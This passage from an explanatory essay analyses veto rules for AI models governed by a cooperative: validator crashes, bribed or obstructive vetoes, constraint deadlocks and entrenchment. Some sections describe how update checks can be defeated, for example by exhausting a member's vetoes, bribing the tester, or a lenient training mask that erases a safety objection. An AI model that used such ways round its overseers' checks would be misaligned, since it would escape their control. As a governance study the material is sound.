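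If vetoes are rationed, a proposer can exhaust a member's supply by submitting more updates that break the member's limit than the member has vetoes. Like the proportional veto, rationing therefore suits preferences, such as how chatty a model should be, but can't protect a fixed limit. A cooperative could reduce the danger by counting a veto against the member's ration only when an independent test fails to confirm it.

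### Validators that stop answering

A member can also obstruct an update unintentionally if its validator crashes. This problem has long occurred in Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software on groups of computers called clusters. Before creating or changing anything in a cluster, Kubernetes can send the request to outside checks called admission webhooks, and it refuses the request if any of them rejects it.

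Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control* gives each check ten seconds to answer by default. The operator can set a check to "Fail", which refuses the request if the check doesn't answer, or "Ignore", which lets the request continue. The default is "Fail", so a broken check has the same effect as one that rejects everything.

An outage at a customer of Jetstack, a company that sets up such clusters, illustrates the danger. Egan describes it in *How a simple admission webhook lead to a cluster outage*. Engineers were upgrading a cluster that many teams used to test their applications. The same upgrade had worked on another cluster earlier that day. This time, one of the cluster's control servers had to update a small configuration record when it started. A webhook was supposed to check that change, but its software had stopped responding, so the control server couldn't finish starting and kept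 crashing and restarting.

The other computers in the cluster then had trouble reporting that they were healthy. An automatic repair system treated the missing reports as failures and repeatedly destroyed and rebuilt the computers, cutting off every team. The engineers ended the outage by deleting the webhook. They later restored it, limited it to the two types of object its policy concerned, and added a monitor to restart it when it froze.

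The change didn't violate the webhook's policy, but the webhook's approval was required for many things that policy didn't cover, much as unanimity requires the insurance member's approval on translation. A per-constraint veto would limit the damage from a crashed validator in the same way as Jetstack's fix.

The risk that an unavailable validator blocks an update grows with the number of validators. If each one works 99% of the time and they fail independently, all three validators in a small cooperative are available 97% of the time, but all 20 in a larger one are available only 82% of the time. Model updates are less urgent than most requests in a Kubernetes cluster, so a cooperative can wait a day and try again. It should also record a missing answer separately from a rejection, as Kubernetes does in its counts of refused requests. Otherwise the other members may mistake a crash for deliberate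 obstruction, or an obstructive member may claim that its validator crashed.

Some failures don't clear up with time. Kubernetes' *Admission Webhook Good Practices* warns that if two webhooks check each other's software and both go down together, neither can restart. *Failing Closed*, the documentation of the policy checker Gatekeeper, describes a similar "admission deadlock". If an operator deletes every computer in a cluster, the checker goes down with them, and the cluster can't add a new computer until the checker approves it.

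The operator can recover by deleting the checker's configuration, because Kubernetes never sends changes to webhook configurations through the webhooks. A cooperative needs the same exception, so that replacing a broken validator doesn't require that validator's approval. But whoever can use the exception can also remove a working veto, so the other members shouldn't be able to use it just because they dislike a verdict. The cooperative could require consent from the validator's owner or, if the owner is unreachable, an outside engineer's finding that the validator is down.

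Gatekeeper lets requests through by default when it is down, and relies on later audits to find any that broke the rules. A cooperative could do the same with an update it hasn't yet released to users, since it can restore the old weights. After release, the update may do harm before an audit finds the problem.

### Vetoes in bad faith

The best-known case of deliberate obstruction is the liberum veto in Poland-Lithuania. Its parliament, the Sejm, passed laws by unanimity, so any deputy could block a law by objecting. From the mid-17th century, an objection to one law also defeated every other law from the same session, because the laws counted as a single whole.

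Czapliński found in *Das Problem der Einstimmigkeit im polnischen Sejm im 17. Jahrhundert* that nine of 56 Polish parliaments (Sejms) ended without a result from 1587 to 1648 (16%), as did 17 of 44 from 1648 to 1696 (39%). The worst period came later, under King Augustus III (1733–1763), when only one Sejm avoided being broken up, according to the historian Mindaugas Šapoka in ldkistorija.lt's *Liberum veto*.

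The nobles knew that majority voting was faster. They kept unanimity partly because deputies represented their districts, much as ambassadors represent states, and no district wanted others to tax it without its consent. They also feared corruption. As Czapliński explains, the king could have bought a majority with titles, pensions and cheap leases on royal land. Under unanimity, a few honest deputies would be enough to stop him.

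That argument is incomplete because a unanimous veto makes obstruction cheap. The lower chamber had about 190 deputies, so a briber would have needed 96 of them for a majority but only one for a veto. After the mid-century wars, the queen and her opponents both bribed deputies to win support, and neighbouring states paid to block decisions they disliked. A competitor that wanted to keep a cooperative's model from improving would likewise need to influence only one member or hack one validator.

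The veto had existed for decades before it did this much damage. Czapliński found that a small group of objectors usually succeeded only if the majority quietly agreed with them. Otherwise the majority ignored them or persuaded them to abstain. In 1655, a deputy shouted that anyone who cast a veto would not leave the chamber alive, and the others answered "Amen". Objectors sometimes fled the hall, and the majority searched the city for them and guarded its gates. Objectors also needed powerful backers, and the Sejm could pretend not to hear a deputy from a minor district.

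Historians disagree about how much to blame the veto. Władysław Konopczyński's classic study judged the Sejm very harshly, and its French translation spread that verdict abroad, as *Funkcjonowanie sejmu w dawnej Rzeczypospolitej* notes. Czapliński and other later historians thought the Sejm had worked reasonably well until about 1650. Šapoka warns against overestimating the veto's importance. Local assemblies took over many decisions when a Sejm failed, and nobles might have ignored its laws even if it had passed them. The nobles could also form a confederation, an emergency alliance whose parliament decided by majority. Poland-Lithuania restricted the veto on tax questions in 1768 and abolished it in 1791, but Šapoka doubts that abolishing it earlier would have saved the state.

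The failure rate more than doubled while the formal rule stayed the same, so unanimity can't be the whole explanation. War, bribery and the loss of informal pressure on objectors all contributed. But a single bribe was enough because the rule required unanimity, and a cooperative that enforced such a rule in software would have none of the informal protections, since the software couldn't overlook a rejection.

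One formal protection is to require a reason for each veto. The Apache Software Foundation, a nonprofit that supports hundreds of open-source projects, lets a qualified contributor veto a change to a project's code. The veto is valid only if it comes with a technical justification, such as that the change opens a security hole or slows the software. Nobody can override a valid veto, but the person who cast it can withdraw it. A majority decides whether to release a finished version, and that decision can't be vetoed.

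A Polish deputy didn't have to give any such reason. Requiring one exposes a member that objects to everything and shows the proposer what to fix. It is much weaker against a member that can find a pretext, because any failed test supplies one. The Self-Evolving Coordination Protocol's demand for a checkable objection has the same weakness. Detailed reasons also reveal even more about the owner's private data than the bare rejections in O'Hare's trial did.

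Outside review goes further, because someone other than the objector checks the reason. O'Hare tried a version of this with a simulated test house that was always right. Suppose instead that the tester has the same error rates as the validators in the earlier examples, missing 10% of violations and wrongly failing 5% of harmless updates, and that its errors are independent of theirs. The tester repeats every failed test, and a rejection counts only if the tester confirms the result. The table shows the effect on the three-constraint cooperative under unanimity.

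| | Without review | With review |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless updates refused, all members honest | 14.3% | 0.7% |
| Harmless updates refused, one member always rejects | 100% | 5.5% |
| Updates that break one constraint admitted, all members honest | 9% | 19% |

Review nearly eliminates wrongful refusals and takes away most of an obstructive member's power. But it also admits about twice as many harmful updates, because a validator and the tester must now both catch a real violation. That may be too many for a constraint on military use. The cooperative could reduce the number by having the tester run a longer and more accurate test than the validators do, since the tester has to examine only the updates that somebody rejected.

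A second test can correct a measurement, but it can't show whether the owner's limit is sensible or was chosen to block a competitor's product. The members therefore have to agree before training starts on the limits and on how much notice an owner must give before tightening one. They also have to choose a tester that none of them controls, because anyone who wants to defeat a veto now needs to bribe only the tester.

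## How conflicting constraints block updates, and ways to end the deadlock

Updates can stop passing even when every member is honest and every validator works. In a deadlock, the admission rule refuses every available update although some member wants a change. This can happen because no model could pass, because one could but the rule rejects every small step towards it, or because the proposer hasn't found it yet. Members have to give something up only if no model could pass. Otherwise they need a different route or a better search.

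### When no model can pass

Suppose a hospital and a school share a chatbot. The hospital requires it to answer no more than 10% of harmful requests, and the school requires it to refuse no more than 5% of harmless ones. The chatbot gives each request a suspicion score and refuses those above a cut-off. Harmless requests score 0 on average and harmful ones 2.5, and both kinds follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The hospital needs a cut-off of at most 1.22 and the school needs one of at least 1.65, so no cut-off satisfies both.

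No cut-off currently satisfies both members, but making the chatbot better at recognising harm can help. If harmful requests scored 3 on average, any cut-off from 1.65 to 1.71 would satisfy both.

Better training can't remove every conflict. Suppose a bank, a borrowers' association and an anti-discrimination charity share a model that decides loan applications. In group A, 60% of applicants would repay, and in group B 40% would. The members set these limits:

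- The association requires the model to approve at least 90% of the applicants in each group who would repay.
- The bank requires it to approve no more than 10% of those in each group who would default.
- The charity requires the two groups' overall approval rates to be within 5 percentage points of each other.

The association's limit requires the model to approve at least $0.6 \times 0.9 = 54\%$ of group A, and the bank's limit lets it approve at most $0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.1 = 46\%$ of group B. The gap is therefore at least 8 points, and a model that made no mistakes would have a gap of 20.

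Any two of the three members could still agree on a model. A model that approves everyone satisfies the association and the charity, one that approves nobody satisfies the bank and the charity, and a perfectly accurate one satisfies the association and the bank. A cooperative that checked its members' limits only in pairs would miss the conflict.

### How many limits to check together

Helly's theorem shows how large a group the cooperative has to check. It applies to convex sets, which contain the whole straight line segment between any two of their points. *Bounding Helly numbers via Betti numbers* (Goaoc, Paták and colleagues, 2013) states the theorem as follows: if every $d+1$ sets in a finite collection of convex sets in $d$ dimensions share a point, then all the sets in the collection share one. Equivalently, if the whole collection has no common point, then some $d+1$ or fewer of the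 sets have none.

The chatbot's cut-off is a single number, so if every pair of members can agree on a cut-off, all of them can. The loan limits apply to four numbers, which are the approval rates in each group for those who would repay and those who would default. All three acceptable sets of rates are convex. Even if 50 more members joined with convex limits on the same rates, any conflict would include a group of five or fewer members whose limits could not all be met at once.

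The theorem fails without convexity. Suppose three members have to agree on a setting between 0 and 3. One accepts anything from 1.1 up, another accepts anything up to 1.9, and the third accepts either 0 to 0.9 or 2.1 to 3. Any two of them can agree, but no setting suits all three. Goaoc and colleagues give a version of this example for any number of sets, in which removing any one set resolves the conflict. *Helly's Theorem* (2015) gives a weaker bound when every overlap consists of at most $r$ separate convex pieces. The number of sets to check together then rises from $d+1$ to $r(d+1)$.

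The set of acceptable weights for a network is rarely convex. For example, if a model multiplies its input by $w_1 w_2$ and must return the input unchanged, the weights $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$ both work, but their midpoint, $(0, 0)$, always returns zero. Even if Helly's theorem applied, its bound of $d+1$ would be useless for a large network, which has billions of weights. The theorem helps only when members set limits on a short list of measured behaviours.

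### Finding the limits that conflict

Optimisation researchers call a set of constraints an irreducible infeasible subsystem if they cannot all be satisfied together but dropping any one makes the rest compatible. *Diagnosing Infeasible Optimization Problems Using Large Language Models* (2023) describes the deletion filter, which finds such a set in one pass. It removes each constraint in turn, leaving it out if the remaining constraints still conflict and putting it back otherwise.

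Suppose a fourth member requires the loan model to respond within a second. The filter removes that limit first and leaves it out because the other limits still conflict. Removing the charity's limit makes the rest compatible, so the filter puts it back, and it restores the association's and the bank's limits for the same reason. After four checks, the cooperative knows that the fourth member's limit is not part of the conflict.

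A problem can contain several minimal conflicts, and *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (2025), which documents a set of optimisation programs, notes that methods for finding one don't guarantee finding the smallest. Identifying any minimal conflict is still far better than guessing. *Exact Feasibility Certification and Optimal Responsibility Allocation for Multi-Robot CBF Safety Filters* (2026) examined 52 conflicts between the safety constraints of simulated robots. Relaxing the constraint identified by a mathematical certificate solved the problem in 94% of cases, while rules of thumb, such as relaxing the constraint between the two closest robots, solved it in only 4% to 6%. The three cases where the certificate's choice failed each had a second conflict.

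Each check in the deletion filter tests whether any model could meet the remaining limits. The cooperative can work this out with simple arithmetic for the loan model, but for a language model it usually has to try to train one that meets those limits, and failing to do so doesn't prove that none exists.

### Mixing several models

Choo, Goldberg and Teh (2026), in *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries*, suggest using several models. The cooperative would send each request to a model chosen at random, in agreed proportions, and members would judge the average result. In one of their examples, each of three models is unacceptable to one of three members, but all three members accept a mixture that uses the models for 25%, 60% and 15% of requests.

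Averaging makes the acceptable sets convex, so Helly's theorem applies. With a list of $m$ models, the proportions of requests they handle have $m-1$ dimensions, so any conflict includes a group of at most $m$ members whose constraints cannot all be met. Members still conflict if, for example, one wants the first model to handle at least 60% of requests and another wants the same for the second. Choo and colleagues argue that members who have proof of such a conflict should change the list instead of searching it for longer.

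Mixing works for limits on averages, such as the share of answers that contain mistakes. It doesn't work for the case of the military member in the earlier cooperative, because a service that sends one request in ten to a model that plans air strikes is still planning them. It can't help with the loan model either, because averaging the approval rates leaves a gap of at least 8 points.

### When every small step fails

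Even if everyone would accept a better model, the cooperative may be unable to reach it one step at a time. Suppose each validator passes an update only if it reduces its owner's error. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of member $i$'s error. A small step $d$ changes that error by about $g_i \cdot d$, so all members pass the step only if

$$g_i \cdot d < 0 \quad \text{for every } i$$

A step that meets this condition follows a common descent direction. Désidéri (2012), in *Multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) for multiobjective optimization*, showed how to construct one. The method takes a weighted average of the members' gradients and chooses the weights that make the average as short as possible:

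$$\min_{\lambda} \Bigl\| \sum_i \lambda_i g_i \Bigr\|^2, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0, \quad \sum_i \lambda_i = 1$$

The model then moves in the direction opposite to the shortest weighted average of the gradients. If the gradients are $(2, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, that average is $0.2 \times (2,0) + 0.8 \times (0,1) = (0.4, 0.8)$. A small step in the direction $(-0.4, -0.8)$ reduces both errors at the same rate.

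When the shortest weighted average of the members' gradients is zero, no common descent direction exists and the model is Pareto stationary. For example, if two members' gradients are $(2, 0)$ and $(-1, 0)$, one third of the first plus two thirds of the second is zero. Any small step that reduces one member's error increases the other's. Désidéri proved that multiple-gradient descent converges to a Pareto-stationary point.

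That point may not be a good place to stop. Suppose the fairness gap is 4.8 points, the limit is 5, and training on new data would raise the gap to 6 before lowering it to 3. If the members vote on every step, they will reject the ones that take the gap above 5 and never see the improvement.

The cooperative can often avoid this by voting less frequently. The proposer trains a private copy, lets its gap rise to 6 and fall to 3, and submits only the finished model. Users never see a model over the limit. The main drawback is that the proposer may waste weeks of computing on an update that the members then reject. A federated system that votes after every round would have to combine many rounds into one proposal.

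A fixed limit can also block a partial repair. In the earlier example, the fairness validator rejected an update that narrowed the gap from 7 points to 6. The owner can avoid this by changing the validator to also pass any update that reduces an existing breach.

### Pareto-Lenient Consensus

*Beyond Compromise* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2026) takes another approach: tolerating a loss on one objective when the others gain enough. It uses this method, called Pareto-Lenient Consensus (PLC), to train language models to be helpful, harmless and funny. The model writes answers, reward models score them on each objective, and training makes the better answers more likely.

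For each token the model writes, training estimates an advantage $A^k$, which measures how much better or worse than expected the token is for objective $k$. The usual method adds these advantages, each multiplied by a weight $w_k$. If one objective's gain cancels another's loss, the sum is zero and the model learns nothing from that token.

PLC first calculates how much the other objectives gain:

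$$S^{-k} = \sum_{j \ne k} \frac{w_j}{\|\mathbf{w}_{-k}\|} A^j$$

Here $\|\mathbf{w}_{-k}\|$ is the length of the vector of the other objectives' weights. If objective $k$ loses and $S^{-k}$ isn't negative, PLC multiplies the loss by a "lenient mask":

$$m^k = \frac{2}{1 + e^{S^{-k}/\tau}}$$

In all other cases $m^k = 1$. The model then learns from $\sum_k w_k m^k A^k$ instead of the ordinary sum. The mask is 1 if the others gain nothing and approaches zero as their gain grows, at a rate controlled by the temperature $\tau$.

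Suppose helpfulness and harmlessness each have a weight of 0.5, $\tau$ is 0.5, and a token has an advantage of 1 for helpfulness. The mask on any loss in harmlessness is then 0.24.

| Advantage for harmlessness | Ordinary sum | Sum under PLC |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| −1 | 0 | 0.38 |
| −3 | −1.00 | 0.14 |
| −5 | −2.00 | −0.10 |

PLC breaks the tie in the second row. In the third row, it encourages a token that ordinary training would discourage, because the mask depends only on how much the others gain, not on how much harmlessness loses.

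Tan and colleagues tested PLC on Llama-3.1-8B, an openly available model with 8 billion weights, using a dataset of about 160,000 conversations. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, graded answers to 500 test prompts on a scale of 0 to 10. The comparison included GAPO, which uses multiple-gradient descent; Rewards-in-Context, which writes the desired scores into the prompt; and Rewarded Soups, which averages the weights of separately trained models.

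| Method | Helpful | Harmless | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLC | 5.71 | 9.28 | 7.49 |
| Better of two single-objective models | 5.79 | 8.47 | 7.13 |
| GAPO | 5.18 | 8.87 | 7.03 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 4.41 | 8.56 | 6.49 |
| Rewarded Soups | 4.03 | 8.33 | 6.18 |

PLC beat GAPO on both objectives, and by a similar margin on a smaller model with about a billion weights (7.56 against 7.07). When Tan and colleagues removed the mask, training levelled off at a lower reward. Still, PLC scored only 0.18 on the harmlessness reward model, which was above GAPO's −0.33 but below the 1.12 of one of the single-objective models.

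The results were also sensitive to the temperature. In a test on humour and helpfulness, the combined score was 2.68 at a temperature of 0.01, 2.72 at 0.05, 1.66 at 0.5, 2.38 at 1 and 1.77 at 5. This uneven pattern may partly be noise. Tan and colleagues list a temperature of 0.5 in their training settings, which had the lowest score in this test, so the method might do better with tuning.

They also prove that PLC can escape a stalemate and eventually settles, but the proofs rest on strong assumptions. The first is that the weighted total curves upwards in the direction that the majority of objectives favours, which nearly assumes that there is a way out. The second is that the advantages shrink to zero as training goes on. Tan and colleagues accept that leniency could otherwise stay active for a long time. The proofs show improvement only in the weighted total, so an objective that lost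 out along the way might never recover.

### Can a constraint tolerate a temporary loss?

A temporary loss on an objective such as humour is harmless, so members should accept it in exchange for a better model later. This reasoning does not extend to constraints. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) distinguishes trade-offs between objectives from "vertical vetoes", such as safety or legal requirements that override helpfulness instead of competing with it.

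PLC's mask treats everything as a trade-off. If the military member's constraint were one of the objectives, that member's objection would count for less as the others gained more from targeting. At a temperature of 0.05 and a gain of 1, the mask is about 4 billionths, so the objection would have almost no effect.

The cooperative could still use PLC to search for models, as long as it trained a private copy and put the finished model through strict validators. Most members should find this acceptable, because a fairness gap of 6 points hurts nobody if the model is never used on applicants. The military member may disagree if the private copy can plan air strikes halfway through training, because someone could steal it and because the member may object to helping build it at all.

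### When nobody has found the model

A cooperative may also be stuck because nobody is looking for the right kind of model. This seems to have happened in a test reported in *Governance-Aware Federated Learning for Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Janardhan, Karthick S and colleagues, 2026). Ten simulated participants trained a small model to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. In each round, an independent verifier recalculated the fairness and other scores that participants reported, and the system accepted each update, reduced its weight or quarantined it.

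An update goes into quarantine if its evidence is forged or it breaches a mandatory policy, however good it is otherwise. A breach of the fairness limit only reduces the update's weight. If every update is in quarantine, the server keeps the old model and refers the round for review.

The fairness limit allowed a gap of up to 10 percentage points between the shares of men and women whom the model predicted to be high earners. Even when all ten participants were honest and had similar data, the system intervened against 99.76% of their updates. Raising the limit to 15 points reduced this only to 98.80%. The trained model had a gap of about 17.5 points, because the participants did not try to reduce it during training. Janardhan and colleagues recommend adding fairness to the training.

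Under unanimity, a validator with the same limit would have stopped training almost completely. Janardhan and colleagues' system kept training only because it allowed the breach to continue. The weights always add up to 100%, so if all ten participants receive the same penalty, each still contributes 10%. A fairness breach alone never triggers the rule for keeping the old model. If the members considered the fairness limit absolute, they would have to make a breach grounds for quarantine. With that rule, the system would have referred the problem for review almost immediately.

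The verifier makes evidence harder to forge. It caught all 250 false reports in the test, while the same system without it caught none. But when honest participants had very different data, the system quarantined 15 of the 50 updates in the final round, 11 of them because the reported and recalculated scores didn't match. A cooperative that keeps the old model whenever no update qualifies therefore needs to know how often its checks quarantine honest updates.

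Proposers can also search more systematically with Choo and colleagues' algorithm. They start with a candidate mixture and ask each member whether it is acceptable. When a member rejects it, they ask further questions until they know that member's limit exactly, then choose a mixture that meets every limit learned so far. The algorithm always finds an acceptable mixture or proves that none exists. However, this is the same probing that exposed a private limit in O'Hare's voting trial, so members would have to decide whether a way out of the deadlock is worth the loss of privacy.

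Choo and colleagues also show that finding the mixture that satisfies the most members is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every large case. Finding a mixture that satisfies everyone, when one exists, is computationally much easier. The NP-hardness matters little in a cooperative of three, where a proposer under majority rule can try each pair.

### The same conflict under four rules

The four rules treat the loan conflict differently. Suppose that in each group, the current model approves 95% of applicants who would repay and 5% of those who would default. It approves 59% of group A and 41% of group B overall, so it breaks only the charity's limit. In the weighted vote, the bank has a weight of 0.5, the association 0.3 and the charity 0.2, and the quorum is 0.6.

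| Update | Who rejects it | Unanimity | Majority | Weighted | Per-constraint veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everyone | Bank | refuse | admit | refuse (0.5) | refuse |
| Approve nobody | Association | refuse | admit | admit (0.7) | refuse |
| Make no mistakes | Charity | refuse | admit | admit (0.8) | refuse |
| Write clearer letters, same decisions | Charity | refuse | admit | admit (0.8) | admit |

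Under unanimity, even the clearer letters are rejected, as the translation update was earlier, so the members keep a model that the charity considers unfair. The per-constraint veto also keeps lending decisions as they are, but it allows the clearer letters.

Majority rule admits all four updates. The members could adopt a model that approves nobody this month and one that approves everybody the next, since each breaks only one limit. The weighted rule gives the bank a veto, which prevents the model from approving everybody but still allows it to approve nobody. No rule can produce a model that meets all three limits, so the members have to break a limit or change one.

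### Who bears the cost

The proposer can first try altering the update until it passes, for example with the projection described earlier. The contributor then pays, because part of its work is lost. In Yoon's cooperative, where filters remove whatever a member's own values forbid, the member with the strictest values pays the most. If $C_i$ is a member's accumulated contribution after filtering, its share of the revenue is

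$$r_i = \frac{C_i^{\alpha}}{\sum_j C_j^{\alpha}}, \qquad \alpha \ge 1$$

Suppose three members would each contribute 10 units, but the insurance objector's filter removes half of that member's contribution. That member's share falls from 33% to 20% if $\alpha = 1$, and to 11% if $\alpha = 2$. Members therefore have a reason to declare weaker values than they hold.

Under an agreed priority order, the lowest-ranked member gives way. *Ontology-Mediated Neurosymbolic Constraint Acquisition from Multiple Stakeholders* (Bischof, Kainz and Valerio, 2026) proposes such an order for a business park that charges electric cars. It ranks drivers' wishes by priority and treats physical limits as absolute. If a driver asks for 90 kilowatt-hours in a battery that holds 60, the system identifies a minimal set of limits that the request breaks, and an AI assistant asks the driver to revise the request. If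 too many cars need a full charge by 16:00, the scheduler gives the lower-priority cars a smaller charge, perhaps 80%.

Bischof and colleagues haven't yet built the whole system, and they warn that people may misreport their priorities to get more. A priority order also can't help when two members regard their limits as absolute, unless one of them agrees before joining that its limits rank second.

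Members can instead share the cost by each relaxing their limit a little. *Feasible Learning* (2025) adds an allowance $u_i \ge 0$ to each limit and penalises large allowances. If the original limits are compatible, all the allowances are zero. In the loan example, let $u_C$, $u_A$ and $u_B$ be the extra percentage points that the charity, the association and the bank allow. A suitable model becomes possible when

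$$u_C + 0.6\,u_A + 0.6\,u_B \ge 3$$

The way the members measure the total cost determines who pays.

| What the members minimise | Charity | Association | Bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the allowances | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum of their squares | 1.74 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| Sum of squares, charity's limit fixed | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Minimising the sum of the concessions makes the charity concede everything, because each point it gives up reduces the conflict most. Minimising the sum of their squares spreads the concessions among the stakeholders. The last row follows the approach of *Feasibility Restoration under Conflicting STL Specifications with Pareto-Optimal Refinement* (2026), which relaxes a vehicle's negotiable rules but keeps its safety rules strict. To stay within the charity's limit, the model would have to turn down more applicants in group A who would repay and approve more in group B who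 would default.

A shared relaxation also gives members a reason to declare stricter limits than they need. If the charity could accept a gap of 6.7 points, it could declare a limit of 5 and end up with almost exactly 6.7 under the squared rule. The members should therefore cap each allowance and settle the formula before they declare their limits.

If each party cares only about its own cases, giving each one its own module means nobody has to give way. O'Hare's *Owned Edits to a Shared Decision Rule* uses this design, which can also be applied to networks that contain more than a published rule. On synthetic data, adding the parties' edits to a network trained on shared records raised its accuracy by 5.4 points. But when two parties set limits for the same part, the lower limit applies, so the strictest party still decides. Separate modules also can't satisfy the military member, which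 objects to what other members do with the model, or the charity, whose limit compares two groups of the same bank's applicants.

With compensation, the members that gain from an update pay another member to accept it. They need to pay only someone whose limit is part of the minimal conflict, so it helps to know what that conflict is. For example, the member that wants answers within a second can't demand money for resolving the loan conflict. Members may still exaggerate the harm to get more money, and some won't consent for any amount.

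Finally, the members can refer the deadlock to a neutral body. They all then face delay and fees, and each risks a decision against it. In the loan example, nobody disputes the measurements, so having a test house repeat them wouldn't help. The members therefore have to agree in advance whether the body may relax a limit, by how much and for how long. Until the body decides, the current model stays in use, which suits the bank and the association better than the charity.

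## Whether a veto entrenches the current model

Critics of vetoes see deadlocks like the one over loans as part of a general problem. Their argument has three premises:

- When the admission rule refuses an update, the current model stays in use.
- The current model suits some members better than others.
- A member with a veto can refuse any update that would make the model suit it less.

If all three are true, a veto protects whichever members the current model already favours, for as long as they choose to use it.

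### The range in which nothing can change

In the earlier chatbot example, the lab's ideal for how readily the model should refuse requests was 0.3, the bank's was 0.6 and the school's was 0.9. The school could get everyone to accept a move from 0.2 to 0.4.

After that, no further update can pass under unanimity, because any increase from 0.4 takes the model further from the lab's ideal and any decrease takes it further from the school's. The same is true everywhere between 0.3 and 0.9, so a model in that range stays where it is.

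Under majority rule, the model can get stuck only at 0.6, because two members would reject any move away from there. Quorums in between freeze part of the scale. Suppose $n$ members' ideals are equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 1, and an update needs $k$ passes, where $k$ is more than half of $n$. Every increase fails if fewer than $k$ members have ideals above the current model, and every decrease fails if fewer than $k$ have ideals below it. The range in which both fail has an average width of

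$$\frac{2k - n - 1}{n + 1}$$

For nine members, this gives:

| Passes needed | Average share of the scale where nothing can change |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0% |
| 6 | 20% |
| 7 | 40% |
| 8 | 60% |
| 9 | 80% |

Under unanimity, the frozen share averages 50% for three members and 90% for 19.

These figures assume that each validator compares an update with the current model. Fixed limits leave more room for change. If the fairness gap is 3 points and the limit is 5, an update that widens the gap to 4 still passes, so the members can adopt any model that meets every limit. The critics' third premise then applies only to an owner that sets its limit at the current model's score, or that tightens it whenever the model improves. Comparing each update with every approved model, which prevented gradual decline in Feng and colleagues' simulations, has an effect similar to tightening the limits. Later updates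 must preserve each gain, so they have less room to trade one behaviour against another.

### Keeping the model is also a decision

Rae (1975) argued in *The Limits of Consensual Decision* that no rule, not even unanimity, can guarantee that nobody has to live with a decision they reject. People who disagree still have to live under some arrangement, and leaving things alone is one of the options. If the chatbot stays at 0.4 for another year, the school spends that year with a model it would have voted to change. If keeping the model also required everyone's consent, members who disagreed would have no permitted option. Unanimity rules avoid this by requiring consent only for changes.

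A defender of unanimity can reply that the members accepted the starting model when they joined. That is a good answer if they had a real choice and the model still behaves as it did then, but not if a founder trained the model first and the others could only accept it or stay out. Under unanimity, a chatbot that starts at 0.5 stays at 0.5 even though nobody voted for that value. The same is true of any starting value the founder picks from 0.3 to 0.9.

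The members can reduce this advantage by voting on the first model as if it were an update, where rejecting it would leave them without a shared model. The founder would then need everyone's consent too, though a founder that could manage alone would still have the stronger bargaining position.

### The same weights in a changing world

A veto preserves the model's weights, but the members care about its behaviour, which can change while the weights stay the same. Suppose users find new ways to phrase harmful requests, and a chatbot's behaviour shifts from 0.4 to 0.32. The bank and the school propose an update to restore 0.4, but the lab refuses because 0.32 is closer to its ideal of 0.3. If the behaviour had fallen to 0.25, the lab would accept a repair, but only up to 0.35.

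Laws have the same problem. A privacy law written for paper files may protect people much less once computers can search the files, even if its wording stays the same. A rule that makes the law hard to amend preserves only its wording, and the people who lost protection then need a large majority to restore it.

A veto can also leave known flaws unrepaired, because a repair may have side effects that a member objects to. Suppose the chatbot sometimes reveals patients' records, and the only available repair makes it refuse slightly more requests. The lab can block the repair or demand something in return. To prevent this, the members could agree on target scores for the model's behaviour and let a majority admit any update that moves the model back towards those scores. They would need tests that can distinguish a repair from a new change of policy.

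### Whether majority rule protects minorities better

People often defend vetoes as protection for minorities. The political scientist Anthony McGann argued in 2004 that majority rule protects minorities better than vetoes do, because it makes bad outcomes easier to undo.

Each member has a set of models that it couldn't replace even by joining forces with others. Raising the quorum takes the power to replace a model from some groups and gives it to no new ones, so it can add models to this set but can't remove any. The worst model in the set can therefore get worse but can't improve. McGann concludes that each member is safest with a simple majority, the lowest workable quorum. With a lower one, one group could vote to replace model A with model B while another voted to replace B with A.

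| Member | Its ideal | Worst model it can get stuck with under majority | Under unanimity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Bank | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 or 0.9 |
| School | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

Raising the quorum can take away a minority's influence. Suppose eight members form three camps that disagree about two behaviours. Two camps have three members each and the other has two. If an update needs five passes, any two camps can admit it, so the small camp has as much influence as either large one. If it needs six, both large camps must agree, and the small camp's votes never matter. If it needs seven, every camp has a veto, and any compromise already in place becomes permanent.

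Members may also defend a model they would like to change. If four of five members must approve, two can block an update together. Both may prefer the update to the current model but block it because they fear it will lead to a second update that they like less and can no longer stop. Laing and Slotznick observed this behaviour in a 1987 experiment.

McGann's result assumes that members choose a rule without knowing what the current model will be. A member that does know can do better with a veto. Suppose the first model can't plan air strikes and every update must pass the military member's validator. If that validator is accurate, the worst outcome for the military member is a model that still can't plan air strikes. Under majority rule, the other two members could approve an update that adds the ability.

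Undoing a decision also requires a partner. The lab can usually find one, because the bank will help it bring the chatbot down from 0.9 to 0.6. The insurance member can't find one if both of the others want insurance scoring. McGann expects a minority in that position to offer its votes on matters it cares less about, and parliaments do make such deals. A validator's owner would have to offer to change the validator's limit instead. Even a successful deal might come too late for the military member, since someone could copy the model in the meantime.

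The historical evidence is also mixed. The parliaments of Sweden, Denmark and the Netherlands decide by majority with few outside checks, and these countries are not known for instability or for mistreating minorities. In the US Senate, a rule that lets a minority of senators hold up a vote helped to block civil rights laws. Those senators were defending an arrangement that harmed a different minority, which had no veto. Likewise, a veto in a cooperative protects a small member only if that member holds the veto and finds the current model acceptable.

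### The value of stability

Some entrenchment is useful. A hospital that has tested its procedures with one version of a chatbot may have to test them again after each update, so it benefits from a rule that makes changes rare. The lab also has good reason to want protection from the other two, who could otherwise move the chatbot as far as 0.9.

Majorities can also act too soon. *Bargaining in the Shadow of Uncertainty* describes a result by Eraslan and Merlo (2002) about groups dividing a sum that may grow if they wait. Under majority rule, they may agree early even when waiting would leave more to share, because members of the current majority could be left out of a later one. Two members of a cooperative might release an unfinished update for the same reason, if each feared that the other would find a different partner next month.

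### Delay in the laboratory

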